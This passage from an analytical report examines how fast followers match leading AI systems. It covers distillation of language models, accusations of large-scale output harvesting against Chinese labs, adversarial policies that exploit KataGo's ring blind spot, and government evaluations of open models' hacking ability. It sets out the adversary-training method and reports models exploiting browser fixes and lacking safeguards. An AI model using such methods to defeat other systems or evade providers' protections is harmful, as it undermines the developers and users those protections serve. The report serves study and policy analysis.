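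A game record also leaves out the search. Suppose again that the search gave move B 80% of its visits and moves A and C 10% each. The record shows only that AlphaGo played B, so a network that trains on it learns to treat A and C, which may be decent moves, as no better than blunders. In principle, the network could learn the 80% to within about five percentage points by seeing 64 plays from the same position, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05, but positions beyond the opening almost never recur. Even repeated positions wouldn't reveal AlphaGo Zero's second choice later in a self-play game, because *ELF OpenGo* notes that AlphaGo Zero always played its most-visited move after the first 30 moves.

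Facebook gave followers much more to copy. Anyone could run the network it released in May 2018, with search, on any position. The 20 million games it published in February 2019 came from a training method that stores the search's probabilities for every move along with the result. Facebook had trained on them with 8 GPUs for about 16 days, so someone starting from the free games would need about 130 GPU-days, a quarter of what KataGo's run took. But the copy might be weaker than the original, because a network that never plays its own games isn't trained on the positions its own mistakes lead to.

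Leela Zero's volunteers copied games played by Facebook's network and added them to the games their own network was producing. Leela Zero eventually surpassed Facebook's program, but it is unclear how much the copied games helped, since Leela Zero was also learning from its own games throughout.

But copying was not necessary. Wu trained KataGo from random play with no outside data, and it still surpassed Facebook's final model. Copying only saved computation, as it did for Jang when he trained against KataGo's networks.

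Facebook also reached superhuman play through self-play, without using outputs from DeepMind's programs. The 26-month lag for a downloadable Go program therefore measures how long it took to rebuild the system independently. Language model developers may catch up in good part by copying the leader's outputs, which is another reason to expect shorter lags for language models.

### What a follower can learn from an answer

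Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. At the time, people often got better results by running many models together, but this was expensive, so the researchers wanted to put the group's knowledge into one model. They noticed that ordinary training treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If a picture shows a fox, the label is only "fox". A trained model might give fox 90%, dog 9% and lorry almost nothing, so a second model trained to match those numbers also learns that foxes look more like dogs than lorries.

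The student's training minimises

−Σ p(x) · log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible output and q(x) is the student's. This has the same form as the part of AlphaZero's training that teaches the network to choose moves. AlphaZero in effect distils its own search into its network.

Customers of a commercial language model don't get its full output probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in the 2015 sense, which trains on those probabilities, is therefore impossible for them, and that people now use the word for training on a stronger model's text. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, similarly defined distillation to the US Senate as prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different model.

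Suppose a follower asks a leader's model to solve an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. What it can learn depends on how much it sees:

| What the follower sees | Closest equivalent in Go | What it can train on |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Who won | One number, at most 10 bits of information |
| The full reasoning | A game record | Several thousand tokens, each one an example to imitate |
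| Probabilities for every token | A record with the search's probabilities | The same tokens, plus how likely the model thought each alternative was |

A bare answer is almost useless to imitate, but a follower can use it to train its own model by having the model attempt the problem many times and rewarding the correct attempts, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects a leader only partly in fields with checkable answers. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't hide what an agent does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action.

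### What the experiments found

Early evidence on copying was discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

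On tests of general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, however, the imitators did no better than before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to produce confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. A larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues reasoned that ChatGPT had learned its abilities from a huge amount of text, and that the imitators couldn't acquire them from a set of examples perhaps a thousand times smaller.

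Copying worked much better on a narrow task. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions resembling one of the tests quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

Reasoning models gave copiers more to learn from, because their outputs show how they reached an answer as well as the answer itself. In late 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1, and reported that it beat o1-preview on the AIME. In the early 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 questions, selected for difficulty and variety. They collected reasoning on these questions from one of Google's Gemini models and used it to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

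| Test | Before training | After training | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 59.6% | 73.3% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead over o1-preview is three or four problems. Some of the gain came from forcing the model to think longer during the test. The model remained far behind on science. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have known most of what it needed, and the examples taught it to work through a problem patiently. This fits the 2023 result. Imitation passed on a manner of answering both times, but this time it was careful reasoning, which improves scores, instead of just a confident tone.

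DeepSeek tried the same thing on a larger scale with its own models, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the smaller Qwen models that learned from it:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
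| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The losses are small on MATH, an easier test, and large on the other two. DeepSeek also ran its reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of that size, training on a strong model's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning.

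Experiments from 2026 show how much the result depends on the student. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the reasoning of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
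| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the reasoning helped enormously on the easy problems. On the hard ones, it added between one and five points beyond training on the answers alone. The starting scores are so low that some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full version.

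Training on another model's answers alone can also make a model worse. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on 500 MATH problems before distillation. Its score was 67.8% after training on a larger Qwen model's full outputs, but 31.4% after training on the answers without the reasoning. The student was already competent, so it had little to gain from a teacher in the same family, and training on bare answers led it to stop showing its work.

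A stronger teacher model doesn't reliably produce a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found tasks where distillation hardly helped and where stronger teachers gave no consistent advantage. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, says that in his experience building open models, the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. If so, followers may not need the leader's newest model as a teacher, and an openly released one may be enough.

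*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that copied data mostly gives a model its starting skill and that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The starting skill still matters because reinforcement learning needs some early successes. If copying raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, its chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right rises from under 2% to 56%. After that, the model has to generate its own attempts, and the follower has to pay for the computation.

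### The accusations against Chinese developers

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek responded in September, when *Nature* published the R1 paper along with the exchanges with referees. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded, as CTV News reported, that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek said this was unintentional.

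DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. This matters less for reasoning than it may seem, because the data ends in July 2024 and OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until that September, so the answers came from ordinary chat models. Tunstall, the referee from Hugging Face, took other laboratories' replications as a sign that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples, though he couldn't be completely sure.

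The accusations of 2026 are more specific. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of doing this with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. The totals in the last column use Lambert's guess that one exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

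| Company | Exchanges | What they targeted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | 130–325 billion |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the volumes for the other two could meaningfully improve theirs. For comparison, Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share may matter more than he thought, because Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. But the exchanges DeepSeek allegedly collected covered a mixture of tasks, and much of their text may have been questions rather than answers.

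The alleged volumes then grew about tenfold. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic said in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. On 8 September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal technique that American companies also used (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

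US and Chinese developers borrow from each other, though in different ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on open-weight models that Chinese companies had released for others to use.

Moonshot has faced the most accusations about particular models. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, claimed that it had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that he had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot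 used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek's newest model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

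Chinese companies very probably did collect outputs from American models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic reported it separately, and Anthropic says it matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which is a hint that some developers in China were doing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Their figures also count only the outputs collected, so they don't show how much those outputs improved the Chinese models.

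### Can a copier pass the leader?

Many people doubt that a developer can overtake the leader by copying its outputs. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum from April 2026, which says that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Zhang reportedly gave a similar reason for ByteDance's ban, that distilling Claude would at best let the company keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

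A student trained only to imitate its teacher has the lowest training loss when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect student is exactly as good as its teacher and makes the same mistakes.

Followers can choose which of the leader's outputs to copy. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 30% of the time and a program can check the answers. If the follower collects eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one correct solution. A student trained only on the correct solutions is imitating something better than its teacher. AlphaGo Zero improved in the same way, since its network learned to copy a search that played better than the network did.

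Some copies have passed their originals. Leela Zero overtook the Facebook program whose games it had used. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Lebovic disputes the White House's claim because he thinks a copy strictly inferior to its source couldn't have GLM-5.1's hacking abilities. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. That is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that Kimi K3 was a copy and because Arena relies on users' votes, and the imitators of 2023 fooled human judges.

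Taking the overall lead is much harder than beating one model on one test. A copier has to wait until the leader releases a model, then collect its outputs and train on them. If the training run takes three months, an illustrative length used by Epoch AI, the frontier moves 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, at a rate of 14 points a year. Leaders also hold some models back for months before release, and could keep the best ones permanently. So a developer that only copies will stay at least a few months behind. This limit doesn't apply to a developer that copies to catch up and then improves its model by reinforcement learning, but from that point it needs as many good ideas and chips as the leader.

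### How many months does copying save?

The most explicit estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as described by ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with the distilled Qwen models.

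Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that copying gives followers several times more ability from the same amount of computation, but not ten times more.

The formula for how long a smaller budget delays a follower can convert Epoch AI's guess into months. If copying cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of s, it shortens the wait by

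ln s / (ln g + ln h) years

where g and h are again the yearly fall in the computation needed and the yearly growth in the follower's budget. The table uses Ho and colleagues' sixfold fall.

| Saving from copying | Months saved if the budget is fixed | Months saved if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 15.4 | 8.1 |

IFP's figure corresponds to about a fourfold saving in computing, because recovering half of a lead that comes from 16 times the computing reduces the ratio to its square root. That fits Epoch AI's "several-fold", but the two estimates are not independent, since both rely on the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Those models are weak evidence because the apparent saving depends largely on the test. Epoch AI found that it was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3,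 which beat open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

None of these estimates is sound enough to rely on. IFP gets its estimate partly by subtraction. If computing alone predicts a lead of 13 months and the observed lead is about seven, something else must explain the difference. Copying is one possible explanation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list others that also depend on the United States, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and returning staff. Chinese developers' own improvements in method could also explain some of it. Lambert doubts that copying is a crucial factor and doesn't expect anyone to be able to express its effect as a time gap.

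The pattern across fields also doesn't show how much of the catching up came from copying. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese models are closest to American ones at coding, which is also what the alleged copying targeted most. But code is easy to check with tests, so reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern without any copying.

A better test may be under way. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data copiers were collecting from Claude by 90% to 99%. If copying is worth half a year, Chinese models should gradually fall further behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December. But Moonshot released that model in October and had allegedly trained it on OpenAI's outputs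 rather than Claude's, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards failed. Chinese developers are also losing access to rented chips, so even a clear slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the loss of copied data.

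## Does matching the leader's scores mean having the same ability?

Two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in ability. Superhuman Go programs beat every professional they met in test matches, yet they had a blind spot that opponents weaker than an amateur could exploit. The leader's program probably had it too, so the blind spot doesn't change the lag in Go. The problem is bigger for language models, because open-weight models match a leader on public tests months before they match it on private tests or long tasks.

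### What matches between Go players left out

A match is a strong test of a Go program because nobody can memorise the answers beforehand and the opponent is trying to win. But it only shows how the program does against the opponents it meets, who may not know its weaknesses.

Facebook's program had trouble with ladders, which are among the first tactics that beginners learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, sometimes right across the board. The outcome often depends on stones far from where the ladder started. People understand this after a few examples. *ELF OpenGo* reports that the network still made mistakes on a test of 100 ladder positions late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts a move reduced the mistakes but did not remove them. Facebook's researchers suspect that the network, which processes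 the board in small patches, memorised particular ladders instead of learning the general idea.

This weakness also affected the games against professionals. The program's estimate of its own winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, and the researchers attribute this to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals couldn't hold on to the advantage and lost all 20 games. DeepMind had also found that its networks learned ladders very late, so Facebook had reproduced this weakness as well as the strength.

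### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The attackers in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* were programs trained only to beat KataGo. The strongest took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, 14% of what KataGo's network had used. The researchers called it an adversary, and its training worked like this:

1. They froze KataGo's network and had the adversary, which started from random play, play against it repeatedly.
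2. They trained the adversary only on its own turns, so that it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but couldn't see the weights.
4. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

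The adversary then played the strongest KataGo network of the time, using 600 playouts a move itself.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 playouts. At 10 million playouts, one move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence.

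Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by steering it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against Leela Zero, Tencent's Fine Art and Facebook's program.

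Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and learned from it since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had found the weakness.

### Patching the blind spot

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 playouts a move. After the researchers trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 playouts a move.

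*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three broader defences, and against each one the researchers trained an adversary that won most of its games.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's playouts per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, continued to the end of 2023 (about a year in all) | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 81% | 512 |
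| A transformer in place of the usual Go network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 playouts won only 4% at 4,096. But another adversary still won 42% against the same defender at 65,536 playouts, and a different one won 56% against KataGo's May 2024 network, also at 65,536 playouts. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones.

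The transformer result suggests that the usual network design doesn't cause the fault. Self-play is a more likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who plays for the ring. If so, any follower that uses DeepMind's method will tend to have the same fault.

Outsiders can't check whether DeepMind's own programs had this weakness, because DeepMind never released them. But in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), DeepMind researchers Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a new copy of AlphaZero and then an opponent to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the opponent won 90% of its Go games when the copy used no search and 65% when it used 800 playouts. So DeepMind's method can produce a program with serious weaknesses, although the 2017 original may have had different ones. Fine Art is better evidence that the ring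 trick would have worked on DeepMind's programs, since Tencent developed Fine Art privately and the trick still worked against it.

Timbers and colleagues also propose comparing such weaknesses by how much training it takes to learn to beat a program. Results against a perfect opponent would not be enough, because it would always beat both a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play and one that always resigns, even though the first is better. Nobody has made this comparison between a Go leader and its followers, so the claim that they were equally fragile is only a reasonable guess.

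### Public tests and private tests

A benchmark for language models is easier to prepare for than a Go match because its questions are fixed. Public questions may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train on very similar ones. Test owners keep some benchmarks private to prevent this.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, put open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The analysts set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months on each. This produced about 110 measurements.

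Most benchmarks leave out some models, which can distort the result. The analysts dropped a mark if no one had tested an important model that would probably have changed the lag a lot. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to make the initial judgments and overruled some of them.

Both groups of tests show the lag at its shortest around January 2025 and growing since then. The groups have no test in common, which makes the trend more believable. The difference between them is harder to interpret, because several things other than preparation for public tests could have caused it:

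- Owners of private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service. They use other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and some of these run open models badly, which lowers the scores.
- Some private tests weren't completely private. OpenAI had access to part of one set of mathematics problems, for instance, which could have raised closed models' scores.
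- All three tests of abstract reasoning in the comparison are private, so part of the difference may come from the subject.

The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more paying business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. They call this speculation.

### Government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the downloaded model on rented servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA, a public science test. It still measured a much longer lag than DeepSeek's chosen tests showed, so poor hosting can't explain the whole difference.

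CAISI did the same with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column compares their odds, meaning successes per failure. A model that rises from 90% to 95% halves its failures, which odds show more clearly than percentages do.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds as a multiple of GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
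| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad science | Yes | 74.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC, competition mathematics | Yes | 95.5% | 96.4% | 1.3 |

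GLM-5.2 is close to GPT-5.5 on the public software test but far behind on the private one, as we would expect if Z.ai had prepared for the public test. The tests also measure different skills, though, and PortBench may be harder. PortBench scores count how many checks a program passes, so the odds are a rough guide for that test.

The hacking puzzles are also public, and GLM-5.2 is almost as far behind on them. Z.ai reported no hacking scores of its own. The gap may therefore depend more on whether a developer targets a test than on whether the test is secret. A follower that wants good publicity has a strong reason to work on the tests that customers look at.

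Developers' own comparisons can be misleading for the same reason. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's choice of tests also affects its findings, and CAISI belongs to the US government, which competes with China over AI. But it chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results, and it published GLM-5.2's scores even on tests where the model did well. A second government reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

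### How far behind are open models at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

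The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't a leading hacking model even when it came out.

AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer lag on network attacks is based on only a few simulations, and a model may get stuck because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

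CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although its general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. Chinese models seem to have improved quickly at hacking in 2026. CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and that hacking was one of the areas where it had improved least.

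In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, based on its own hacking index and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. This is within AISI's range but longer than the four months Epoch AI had found for general ability earlier in the year. The difference may be due to the different tests used. It may also be due to two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its July estimate couldn't show how soon open models would match those jumps.

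*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the best American models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

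Kimi K3 was clearly better than the best open model of a month earlier and clearly worse than the leaders. How capable it looks depends heavily on the measure, because it completed the whole network attack but failed at every one of the hardest browser exploits.

### Which ability matters for proliferation?

Most of the lags above compare typical scores, which help show how quickly a follower improves but average over many tasks and attempts. Someone worried about misuse may care more about what a determined person can get out of a model, and a company that wants to automate an employee's work may care more about how often the model fails.

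| What counts as a match in hacking | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score on short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind |
| Typical progress in a long attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months behind |
| First success on a very hard set of long tasks | Kimi K3 | roughly 4 to 6 months behind |
| Completing a long attack most of the time | Kimi K3 | not matched by July 2026 |

The third result comes from Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved anything in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July, now has as well. Irregular also found Kimi K3 much better than GLM-5.2 at recovering from failed approaches, so the lag in reliability may be shrinking too.

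A patient attacker can make up for much of a model's lower reliability by paying for more attempts. If a model completes an attack 10% of the time, 29 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with three attempts for a model that succeeds 65% of the time. AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 29 attempts at that price would cost about $1,300.

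Retrying helps less when failures have consequences. The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model faces no penalty for tripping an alarm, whereas a company under attack may notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. Some jobs also require several successes in a row. A model that succeeds 65% of the time gets three in a row 27% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time does so 0.1% of the time. These calculations rest on only ten attempts per model. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so Kimi K3's disadvantage could be much smaller or larger.

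Effort also includes adapting the model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, a bigger difference than that between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the mathematics tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who have the weights can go further and train the model on the task they care about.

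They can also remove its safeguards. The government tests measured the American models with some misuse protections switched off, which members of the public can't do. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks. An open model that is half a year behind may therefore be more useful than the leader's current one to someone with bad intentions and no special access.

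Whether a model can do a particular harmful thing may then matter more than how far it is behind the frontier. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the frontier.

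## Do other AI breakthroughs follow the Go pattern?

Superhuman Go took 26 months to reach the public, longer than most other famous AI systems that outsiders have since rebuilt. A free image generator followed OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in under five months, and a free counterpart to AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of molecules, followed in about six. A counterpart to GPT-3 took 23 months. Nobody has shown that an open program matches DeepMind's AlphaStar at the video game StarCraft II. We can't tell from Go alone which of its features set the pace, but comparing it with other systems can rule out some explanations.

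### GPT-3: two years for a three-month project

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access to it without releasing the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but held back its paper for about nine months. The public had to wait until May 2022 for Meta's OPT-175B, and even then researchers had to apply for the weights.

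Cottier counts a model as a replication only if someone trains it from random weights with the same design and it scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B was the only successful replication of GPT-3 he found. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried, using chips a cloud company lent for free, but its largest model was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

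| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's project took less than three months, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. So roughly 16 of the 23 months passed before Meta started. Similarly, Facebook's Go team started about 22 months after the Seoul match and had a superhuman program about four months later.

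The final run became seven times cheaper mainly because Meta used newer chips, which Cottier says could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. In Go the saving came from better methods, since KataGo and Facebook's program ran on the same model of GPU. Language models were about to benefit from better methods too. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and Cottier calculates that correcting this would let developers train a GPT-3 equivalent with about a third of the computation.

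Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes.

### Pictures and proteins

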